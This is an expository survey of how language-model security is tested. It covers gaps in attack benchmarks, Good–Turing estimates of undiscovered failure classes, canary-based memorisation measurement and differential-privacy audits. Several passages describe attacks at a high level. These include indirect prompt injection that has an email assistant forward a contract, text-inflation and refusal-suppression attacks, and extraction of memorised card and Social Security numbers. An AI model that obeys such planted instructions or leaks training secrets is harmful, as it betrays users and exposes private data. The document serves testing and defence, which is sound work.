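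None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, although researchers have published attacks that work. One attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much text while their answers stayed correct. All six benchmarks score the content of the answer, so they would not detect this attack, even though it increases the customer's bill. The benchmarks also omit model internals. On one set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 69% of the time, while an attack that suppresses refusal words during generation succeeded 96%. Several techniques in this column require access to the model's weights, so they matter most for models whose weights are public.

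The scammer's email fits the matrix awkwardly. When the assistant displays his link in a summary, the harm comes from its output, so the rule puts the attack under safety bypass by indirect injection. That cell has no leaves because, the team explains, an attack there must beat both the separation of instructions from data and the training to refuse. But a model has little reason to refuse to print a link, so the scammer may have to beat only the first defence.

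### Why coverage is 25% by cells and 80% by leaves

Coverage is much higher when measured by leaves instead of cells. The six covered cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 80%. Researchers have described the most attacks in the areas that benchmarks test, and safety bypass alone accounts for 74% of the leaves.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of leaves shows how much researchers have studied a threat rather than how dangerous it is. This is a good reason not to rely on the 80%. But counting cells also involves a judgement about importance, since it gives the one leaf for service disruption by obfuscation as much weight as the 125 leaves for safety bypass by obfuscation.

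Neither figure measures how thoroughly a benchmark tests a cell. HarmBench's 18 methods can't test all 364 leaves in its four cells, but the 80% figure counts all of those leaves as covered. Excluding the two partly covered cells lowers coverage to 4 of 24 cells (17%) and 55% of leaves.

One covered cell, information exfiltration by indirect injection, has no leaves. The team calls this a gap in its collection of papers, but it probably reflects how the team sorted its leaves rather than a lack of published attacks. InjecAgent alone has 32 data-stealing attacks, each combined with 17 user tasks, and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot allowed an attack of this kind.

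### How reliable the audit is

The team tested both steps it had given to Gemini. To check extraction, an expert read 13 papers. Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks in them (89%) and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, which is worrying in a search for neglected threats.

Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's labels and judged 92% correct (95% confidence interval 87% to 95%). Only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. Two experts who independently labelled 115 attacks chose the same cell 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 then relabelled the 200 attacks and agreed with Gemini on the target in 94.5% of cases, on the cell in 80.5% and on the leaf in 63%. The labels are therefore more reliable for the attacker's goal than for the method. The 92% also depends on how strict the reviewer is. One expert accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other only 72%,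 largely because the stricter one wanted the most specific leaf available.

These errors hardly affect the count of six cells, because the team assigned the benchmarks to cells by reading their documentation. They affect the number of leaves in each cell more, and therefore the 80% figure.

The choice of papers is another weakness, since the team doesn't publish its criteria for including them in the database. When the team compared the database with an independent survey, it found that the database had only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, although its taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18. The team argues that a bias towards popular subjects would strengthen its conclusion, because neglected threats would be even more neglected than they appear. This seems backwards, because if the database has too many jailbreak papers, other threats make up a larger share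 of the full literature than of the database.

The matrix also excludes two kinds of failure, so a benchmark could fill all 24 cells without testing for either. Gemini identified 414 types of attack on training, such as poisoned training data, but the team left them out. The team also told Gemini to ignore failures that nobody causes deliberately, such as the loss of the "not" from the doctor's email.

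### Which attacks on agents researchers have tried

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compare the known threats for AI agents with those that have been tested. They reviewed 66 studies and identified 32 families of threats. To see which threats researchers had tried on working agents, they examined 11 benchmarks and the 22 studies that had released code, attack prompts or other material for inspection. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Seven of the 22 tested a defence.

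The 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Attacks that persist between sessions and failures of human oversight get less attention. Approval failures were the Microsoft red team's most consistent finding, so there may be little public research on the kind of failure that a company's own testers found most consistently.

Baek and colleagues repeatedly warn that these gaps describe only the studies they selected. Researchers may have tested a missing threat without releasing their materials. A threat tested only on single agents may also work on groups. The evidence for a threat with many studies may still be weak. The benchmarks offer little independent confirmation, because 10 of the 11 are associated with studies in the same selection.

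The review shows that the 25% in the Palo Alto Networks audit depends on which benchmarks the team chose. Only InjecAgent and AgentDojo appear in both papers. The review also includes AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful multi-step task when a user asks it to. The output-or-action rule classes this as system hijacking, and the request comes directly from the user rather than through outside material. AgentHarm would therefore probably fill at least one cell that Iyer and colleagues leave empty. The gap in service disruption seems to depend less on the choice of benchmarks, because none of the 11 focuses mainly on it.

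Benchmarks that cover the same cell may use different definitions of success. Baek and colleagues distinguish *model compromise*, in which an attack changes the model's response, from *agent compromise*, in which it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. *System impact* requires a verifiable harmful or unauthorised change. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the email assistant to forward a contract. The assistant might repeat the instruction in its summary, select the forwarding tool, or send the contract. A benchmark that counts the altered summary as a success will report a higher success rate than one that checks whether the contract reached the attacker's mailbox.

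Results from one group of agents may also not apply to another. One study in the review intercepted messages between agents and found that agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. Another measured leaks of personal data and found that chains generally leaked less than most other arrangements. Testing one attack on one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about groups of agents in general.

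### Estimating the classes nobody has found

Counts of published attacks can't include attacks that nobody has described. Good–Turing estimation uses the rare classes in a sample to give some information about these missing attacks. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who reported on his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The estimated chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of findings and *f*₁ is the number of classes with exactly one finding. Suppose testers have 200 findings about the email assistant, and 12 of them are the only finding in their class. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

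This works because each of the 200 findings is equally likely to come last if their order is random. The last finding would have added a new class only if it was one of the 12, because only their classes are absent from the other 199 findings. The chance of that is 12 in 200, and the next finding should have about the same chance of adding a new class.

Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the missing mass, which is the combined probability of all undiscovered classes. It doesn't determine how many classes are missing. A missing mass of 6% could be 12 classes with a probability of 0.5% each, or 600 at 0.01% each. It also doesn't account for severity, so a flaw that exposes the whole mailbox counts as much as an equally likely one that misspells a name.

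The 6% applies to findings, not to uses of the assistant. If testers get one finding in every 50 sessions, they need 10,000 sessions to collect 200 findings. The chance that the next session reveals a new class is then 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

With 200 findings the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of classes, provided that the findings are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by no more than

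1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

For 200 findings and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this margin is about 36 percentage points, so an estimate of 6% guarantees only that the missing mass is below 42%. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes more than 7,000 findings. The actual error will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but a team shouldn't treat 6% as very different from 4% or 9%.

Good and Toulmin devised a related formula for estimating how many new classes further testing will reveal. To estimate how many will appear in the next 200 findings, testers take the number of classes found once in the first 200, subtract the number found twice, add the number found three times, and so on. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the formula works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. To make the same estimate for the next 2,000 findings, for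 example, testers would have to multiply the number of classes found three times by 1,000, so one more or one fewer of those classes would change the estimate by 1,000.

All of these estimates depend on how finely testers divide their classes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of classes seen once. If testers counted each wording of a hidden instruction as its own class, the 12 could become 60, raising the estimate to 30% even though the assistant would be no more dangerous.

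### When testers search in similar ways

Good–Turing estimation assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the mix of failures people want to predict. Suppose ten testers who took the same course spend a month trying role-play and encoded text. They produce 200 findings in 15 classes. No class has only one finding, so the estimated chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is 0%. This may be accurate for the same testers, but a scammer who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation could produce a new class on his first attempt. The findings repeat because the testers share habits, so the repetition is very little evidence of how many other threats exist.

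Testers who copy each other's successes also lower the estimate, because a rare class soon has several findings. Deleting duplicate reports raises it. If a team keeps only one report per class, every class appears once and the estimate is 100%. The team should keep its duplicates and record who found each one. It can also bring in testers with a different background. If the estimate was 6% but 30 of the new testers' first 100 findings belong to new classes, the original team was searching too small an area.

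Software testers have for years used the method with fuzzers, programs that feed other software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats fuzzing as the discovery of species and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a fuzzer has found no errors, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that its next input will expose one. But the estimate applies only to code the fuzzer can reach, and *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fuzzer can't find bugs elsewhere. Böhme also examines the bias that arises when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose new inputs, as red teamers normally do.

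Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, take their sample from users instead. If each report from a beta test represents a random user's encounter with a defect, the share of reports describing a defect that was reported only once estimates the chance that another user encounters an undiscovered one. This estimate is conservative only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 50 reports about 20 equally common bugs, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the mean true value was 7.7%, but in 43% of the samples the estimate was too low and a developer would have underestimated the risk.

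Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to AI by estimating the chance that a system's next output contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. An ordinary Good–Turing bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks it after every test and stops when it looks low enough may stop because of a lucky result. Li and colleagues construct a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checks.

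The method can also adjust for a known difference between the test tasks and real use. This makes it promising for accidental failures, because a developer can sample what ordinary users ask for. Attacks are much harder to sample, because nobody knows what mix of methods attackers will use, and they change it when a defence starts to work.

### Whether red teams look too narrowly at models

Coverage figures and Good–Turing estimates both count failures that appear in testing. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should look beyond testing the model, which they call *micro-level* red teaming. They propose *macro-level* red teaming of the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They add a *meta-level* for risks from interactions between technical parts, organisations and the places where people use the system.

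For the email assistant, a macro-level team would first ask whether people need summaries, or whether a better junk filter would solve the problem. During design, it would ask whether users will stop opening the original emails and so never notice when a summary leaves out a "not". At retirement, it would check whether backups still contain the assistant's notes about private mail. The Palo Alto Networks matrix has no cell for any of these questions. Testing single sessions would also miss the change in users' habits, because that change could take months.

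One reply is that researchers have already started looking beyond the model. In the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected, safety bypass fell from 92% of attack groups in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while system hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The benchmarks in the agent-security review include tools, memory and groups of agents. This reply answers the complaint about software better than the one about people, because the studies in that review still cover human oversight less.

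Narrow tests also have practical advantages. Testers can repeat them on each new version of a model, and a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on any product built on it. Whether users rely too heavily on summaries has to be studied product by product, and the answer is hard to include in a coverage figure. A company could reasonably leave such questions to user researchers or to the managers who approve the product, as long as somebody actually does that work. Majumdar and colleagues cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which considers AI red teaming only one part of testing and evaluating AI.

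Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that organisations would have to change for departments to work together and share findings, as their proposal requires. They add that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour varies between attempts, and that testers need better tools for tracing a flaw from one component to another.

The wider approach is most useful when a failure depends on what a person does, for example if a tired user approves requests without reading them.

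## Measuring memorisation with planted canary sequences

Testers can check for leakage of training data more precisely than for most other threat classes because they can plant the data themselves, as the shop did with its invented customer's reference number. Even when a chatbot prints the wrong number, its weights may still hold much information about the right one, which the exposure score can detect.

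### Memorisation, extraction and generalisation

A model has memorised a sequence if its weights store information about that particular sequence, beyond what the model has learned about language in general. Extraction means recovering the sequence from the model. Generalisation means producing text by applying learned patterns, which can also produce text that was never in the training data.

A model can print a sequence without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later prints those digits may have stored them or worked them out. A model can also have memorised a sequence that nobody manages to extract. If the shop's chatbot ranks the planted number 1,000th out of a trillion possible numbers, it has almost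 certainly stored something about that number, but it will probably print one of the 999 ranked higher.

A common test for memorisation is to give the model the first half of a text and see whether it completes the second half. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show how this can mislead in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

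The passages that Liu and colleagues traced had near-duplicates in the data, such as a famous quotation with different punctuation. When they also deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with the originals, the new model completed about 1% of the originals. Many of those it completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Random digits rule out both explanations, because no near-duplicate of the shop's reference number exists unless somebody copied it, and the model can't work the number out from a pattern. Morris and colleagues used random data for the same reason when they measured how much a model can store. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, although *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 in a different set-up.

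At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it can't have stored more than a small fraction of it word for word. But it could still have stored someone's phone number, because nine random digits take up only 30 bits.

### The Secret Sharer method

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard way to measure memorisation with canary sequences. It has five steps:

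1. Choose a format with a blank part, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. The blank part determines the number of possible sequences, here one billion.
2. Draw the nine digits at random.
3. Insert the completed sentence into the training data a set number of times.
4. Train the model with the same settings as the version that people will use.
5. Calculate how likely the model considers the canary and each alternative, and rank them from most to least likely.

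In the last step, the tester feeds the sentence to the model one token at a time and records the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence.

The probability a model assigns to the canary means little by itself. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The alternatives to the canary differ from it only in their digits, so knowledge of English can't explain why the canary ranks above them.

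The exposure of a canary is

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the canary).

For nine random digits, the first term is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 29.9. The table gives the exposure for several ranks and, in its last column, the chance that a canary would rank at least that high if the model had memorised nothing about it.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure in bits | Chance without memorisation |
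|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | Certain |

Exposure also measures how much the model helps someone guess the number. Without the model, a guesser needs about 500 million attempts on average. With the model, she can try the numbers in order of likelihood, so a canary at rank 1,000 takes 1,000 attempts. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of attempts.

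### Estimating exposure from a sample

Carlini and colleagues scored all one billion alternatives to a nine-digit canary, but they estimate that scoring every possible credit card number could take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor. Testers can instead score a random sample of alternatives and calculate the share that are at least as likely as the canary. Exposure is approximately −log₂ of that share. If 20 of 10,000 sampled alternatives are at least as likely as the canary, the share is 0.2% and the exposure is about 9 bits.

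Sampling fails when the model has memorised the canary well, because the sample will probably contain no alternative that ranks above it. If none of 10,000 sampled alternatives ranks higher, the tester can be 95% confident that the exposure is above 11.7 bits, but for a canary with nine random digits it could be as high as 29.9 bits.

For these cases, Carlini and colleagues fit a lopsided bell curve to the scores of the sampled alternatives. They use the area under the curve beyond the canary's score to estimate the share of alternatives that would beat it. The curve fitted their nine-digit data well, and a statistical test on a million samples found no significant difference between the two. This is weaker support than it seems, because such a test mostly checks the middle of the curve and the estimate depends on its far end. The estimated exposure can also exceed the true maximum. For example,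 a nine-digit canary can get an estimate of 35 bits. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because it separates a canary that barely came first from one that won by a wide margin.

### What the score means when nothing was memorised

A model that has never seen the canary may still rank some numbers higher, such as those with repeated digits. But the tester drew the canary's digits at random, so the canary is equally likely to have any rank. It scores at least *t* bits only if it ranks in the top 1/2ᵗ of the list, which has a probability of about 2⁻ᵗ. That is about 3% for a score of at least 5 bits and about 0.1% for at least 10 bits. This reasoning would fail if the tester had chosen 123456789, because many models would rank that number highly without having seen her sentence.

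*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates the exposure testers should expect from a large group of canaries when the model has memorised none of them. The median is 1 bit, and a quarter of the canaries score 2 bits or more. The mean is higher, at about 1.44 bits, because a few canaries score very high by chance. Jagielski therefore prefers the median, and advises testers to compare their results with these baselines. The paper also relates exposure to membership inference (deciding whether a text was in the training data) and to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one example.

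Some writers use zero as the baseline instead. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, states that an exposure of 0 means no memorisation. That score actually means that the canary ranked last, which is as unlikely as ranking first if the model has not memorised it. A tester who expects zeros could mistake a median exposure of 1 for a small leak.

Testing many canaries also makes it more likely that one will score high by luck. With 100 canaries and no memorisation, the chance that at least one scores 10 bits or more is about 9%. A tester who reports only her highest score should allow for this.

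A low score may also reflect the tester's choice of prompt. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, average exposure rose from 6.1 to 7.5 bits when they scored the same canary together with the characters around it.

### The first experiments

Carlini and colleagues began with a very small model of about 600,000 parameters and the Penn Treebank, about 5 megabytes of newspaper text. They inserted one canary, "The random number is 281265017", once. Training made several passes over the data, so the model processed the canary more than once. Afterwards the canary ranked first out of one billion candidates, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. They got the same result in dozens of runs.

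Memorisation does not appear to come from overfitting, in which a model trains for so long that it learns its examples by heart and gets worse at handling new text. To test this, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on 5% of the data, so that it would overfit quickly. Exposure peaked after the tenth pass, when the model was at its best on new text, and then fell slightly. Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and dropout, did not reduce exposure. A developer therefore can't rule out memorisation by checking that a model performs well on new text.

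High exposure also made extraction feasible. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that extends the most likely beginnings first, so it rarely tries numbers that start with unlikely digits. It found the nine-digit canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In a test with random two-word phrases, the program always extracted the phrase when its exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. The program needs the model's probabilities, which many public products don't reveal, so Carlini and colleagues don't call it a practical attack.

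They then looked for real secrets in the emails of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during a US government investigation. They trained a separate model on the emails of each user who had sent a credit card or Social Security number. They extracted three of the ten secrets they report, each in under an hour.

One Social Security number with an exposure of 32 bits was extracted, but a credit card number with 36 bits was not, because the maximum exposure is higher for longer numbers. A Social Security number has nine digits, so 29.9 bits is enough for it to rank first. A credit card number has 16 digits and a maximum of about 53 bits, so at 36 bits more than 100,000 other numbers still rank above the right one.

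The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users, so a memorised phrase could appear in a stranger's message. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words. When a canary made up about one in a billion of the training sequences, exposure was negligible. With 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10 bits, meaning the model gave the canary about 1,000 times the probability it otherwise would have, but this was too low to extract the canary. Carlini and colleagues think one reason was the huge amount of data, which the model went through only once.

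Canaries can also help a developer choose between ways of training. Carlini and colleagues trained another model with two groups of settings and reached nearly the same accuracy with both. With the first group, a canary became extractable after about ten insertions, while the second led to much less memorisation. A developer who compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the second.

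### Repetition, model size and timing in larger models

The models in *The Secret Sharer* are tiny by current standards, and training a large model several times just to vary its canaries is expensive. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, training each size on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted texts. They inserted texts such as book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, and randomly chose whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

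Most of these texts aren't random strings, so a model could partly guess them. Wei and colleagues instead relied on random assignment, which makes texts with no copies as easy to guess, on average, as texts with 16 copies. Any difference in how the model handles them must therefore come from the copies. They didn't calculate exposure, but one of their measures is similar. They paired each inserted text with one that was left out and checked how often the model assigned a higher probability to the inserted one. Without memorisation, the rate would be 50%. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

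| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy made little difference in this model, which fits an earlier result. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 94% of the sequences memorised by a 6.9-billion-parameter model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. But the average effect can be small even when a model has learned a few texts well, and one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks for Hubble models trained on the smaller collection.

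The larger model memorised more than the smaller one from the same number of copies. With the same insertions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, so memorisation depends on a text's share of the training data as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger collection. This is easy for a company with plenty of other text but impossible for a shop with only 5,000 letters.

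The results also depended on how the researchers tested for memorisation. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection assigned the passage a significantly higher probability, but it got better at reproducing passages word for word only from 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who had the rest of the text could pick the missing detail from a list almost every time, while one who had only the person's name did much worse.

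To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the texts during only part of training. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of the texts. When all the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained with insertions throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training so that the model can forget it.

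This advice may not work for fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested the advice at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to sort bank customers' questions. They inserted 64 canaries, each linking an invented customer to a random four-digit code. The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is 13.3 bits.

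Median exposure was 3.7 bits when each canary appeared eight times in the first fifth of training, and 13.3 bits when the eight appearances came in the last fifth. This agrees with the Hubble result, but these runs used a constant learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights), and developers often reduce it towards the end of training. With a falling learning rate the result reversed, to 8.8 bits for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones, probably because the last corrections were too small to change the weights much. Developers who want to place sensitive data where it is least likely to be memorised should first test canaries with their own training schedule.

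### How canaries affect each other, and when models copy

*The Secret Sharer* suggests inserting several canaries different numbers of times in one training run, which saves money. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this can distort the results. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary in the run appeared four times, but 13.3 bits when the run also contained more frequent canaries. Perhaps the model learns from the frequent ones that a name in this format goes with a particular code, which makes the rare ones easier to learn.

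Wei and colleagues checked for a similar effect and found hardly any. The results may differ because they compared different kinds of text, such as biographies and book passages, while Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries all had the same format. Real customer letters often share a format too, so a shop that tests one canary by itself could underestimate the risk to its customers.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that models showed little sign of memorising a code they could copy from the question. In their main tests, the customer's question had a blank where the code should be, so the model could produce the code only by memorising it. Median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances. They then left the code visible in the question during training and hid it only when they measured exposure. Even after 64 appearances, the median stayed below 1.2 bits, close to the 1 bit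 expected without memorisation. The model had learned to copy whatever code was in the question, and when they put in a different one, it printed that code every time.

The content of the email assistant's training examples therefore strongly affects what it memorises. Suppose its developer fine-tunes it on real emails paired with good summaries. If a phone number in the summary also appears in the email, the assistant can learn to copy it and may store very little. If an employee added the number to the summary from a customer database, the assistant has nothing to copy and is more likely to memorise it. The developer should therefore plant canaries of both kinds and measure exposure with the number hidden from the assistant. If the number is left visible, the assistant can copy it, and the developer could mistake the copying for a leak.

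Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure in the copying case doesn't guarantee privacy. When the question contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary digits, exposure was usually between the levels measured with a visible code and with a blank.

### A way of training that reduces memorisation

Researchers have also used planted text to test Goldfish loss, a training method that ignores the model's errors on some tokens so that the model never learns a passage as one unbroken sequence. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models by scoring, from 0 to 1, how closely their continuations of passages from old books match the original text. After 128 exposures to each passage, a normally trained model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, although the method had ignored only 2% of the tokens.

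*Apertus* (2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained with this method. They reproduced book passages inserted up to 128 times in their training data no better than passages they had never seen, with a score of about 0.18.

These tests inserted exact copies, and the method may protect less well when the training data contains variants of a text. Liu and colleagues took a short text that the models hadn't seen and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of it, each with different tokens replaced at random. After fine-tuning on versions in which about half the tokens were wrong, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A model could memorise a letter that customers have forwarded, quoted and retyped many times in the same way, because the tokens that the training procedure ignores in one version may count in another.

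## From planted sequences to a bound on privacy leakage

Exposure measures how strongly a model has memorised one canary. A developer who trains on customers' private letters may make a much broader claim, that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any one customer. Differential privacy quantifies such a claim, and testers can use canaries to try to refute it.

### Membership inference

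Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In the simplest method, the tester measures how well the model predicts the text and answers "member" if the prediction is good enough. This is easier than extraction because the tester already has the text, but it can still do harm. If a clinic trains a chatbot on letters from patients with one illness, anyone who learns that a man's letter was in the data also learns that he has that illness.

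The true-positive rate is the share of members (texts that were in the training data) that the test recognises. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Overall accuracy can hide a serious leak. A test that identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses about the rest is right only about half the time, yet it exposes ten people. Testers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

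The comparison is fair only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which membership inference mostly failed on large language models and apparent successes came largely from differences between the two groups of texts. If the members are news articles from 2023 and the non-members are from 2025, a test can separate them by date alone. Canaries avoid this problem because the tester can write them all the same way and choose at random which to insert.

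### Differential privacy

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of these results. In the standard definition, which Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, also use, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

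P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ.

Here *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, *S* is any set of possible models, and e is about 2.718. With ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) both at 0, every result is equally likely with or without that person, so the model can't have learned anything from the data. With ε = 1, one person's data can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, and with ε = 4 by at most about 55. δ adds a small allowance to this limit, such as one in 100,000.

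Suppose that the shop's chatbot, if trained without Mrs Okafor's letter, would have a one in a million chance of answering some prompt with her phone number. If the training procedure has ε = 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, adding her letter can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million.

Developers usually get such a guarantee from a training method called DP-SGD. It limits how far any one example can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the total. A proof gives an upper limit on ε for the whole training run. But this limit may be higher than necessary, and the code may contain a mistake, such as adding too little noise. A privacy audit attacks the model to find a lower limit on ε. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code is probably wrong.

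### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

The audit follows directly from the definition. Let *S* be the set of all models for which the tester's rule would answer "member" about a particular canary. If the canary was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

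TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the test recognises 40% of the inserted canaries and wrongly picks out 1% of those left out. With a negligible δ, e^ε must be at least 0.40/0.01 = 40, so ε is at least ln 40, or about 3.7. A claim of ε = 2 would be wrong, because under that guarantee no test with a 1% false-positive rate could recognise more than 7.4% of the canaries. A claim of ε = 4 would be consistent with this result, since it allows up to 55%.

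The tester can apply the same inequality to the answer "non-member". The test gives that answer for 99% of the canaries left out and 60% of those inserted, so ε must be at least ln(99/60), or 0.5. This bound is also valid but much weaker.

The bound of 3.7 applies if the tester knows both rates exactly, but she only has estimates from a limited number of trials. To be safe, she should calculate the bound from the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. The table shows the results for a tester who trains the model many times, half of them with the canary and half without, and always observes a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence.

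| Runs with the canary | Runs without it | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30% | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 39% | 1.2% | 3.5 |

Most of the loss comes from the false positives. In the first row, the observed 1% is a single false positive, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even a test that made no mistakes in those 200 runs would prove only that ε is at least 3.3, and no developer would train a large language model 200 times for an audit.

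### Replacing many runs with many canaries

Steinke and colleagues' method needs only one training run:

1. Write a large number of canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by how well the model predicts it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
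5. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a particular canary is in the data are even. If the training procedure is differentially private with a negligible δ, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The tester's guess is therefore right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 75% for ε = 1.1 and 98% for ε = 4. If her guesses exceed this limit by more than luck can explain, ε must be larger than assumed.

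The tester can treat her guesses almost like separate training runs because the guarantee holds whatever else is in the dataset. Even if she knew how all the other coins had landed, her chance of guessing the last one would have the same limit. Other researchers had already attacked many canaries in one run, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is valid. The proof requires a separate coin flip for each canary. If a single flip decided whether all 1,000 canaries were included, it would change 1,000 records at once, and differential privacy protects a group of records much less than a single one.

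Suppose the tester writes 1,000 canaries, guesses about 100 of them and gets 90 right. A success rate of 90% corresponds to ε = ln 9, or about 2.2, but after allowing for luck, she can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 1.6. If she got all 100 right, the bound would be 3.5, so she can't refute a claim of ε = 4 with 100 guesses, however badly the model leaks. More guesses would raise this limit, but only if they stayed accurate. Guesses about canaries with middling scores are often little better than coin tosses, which lowers the success rate.

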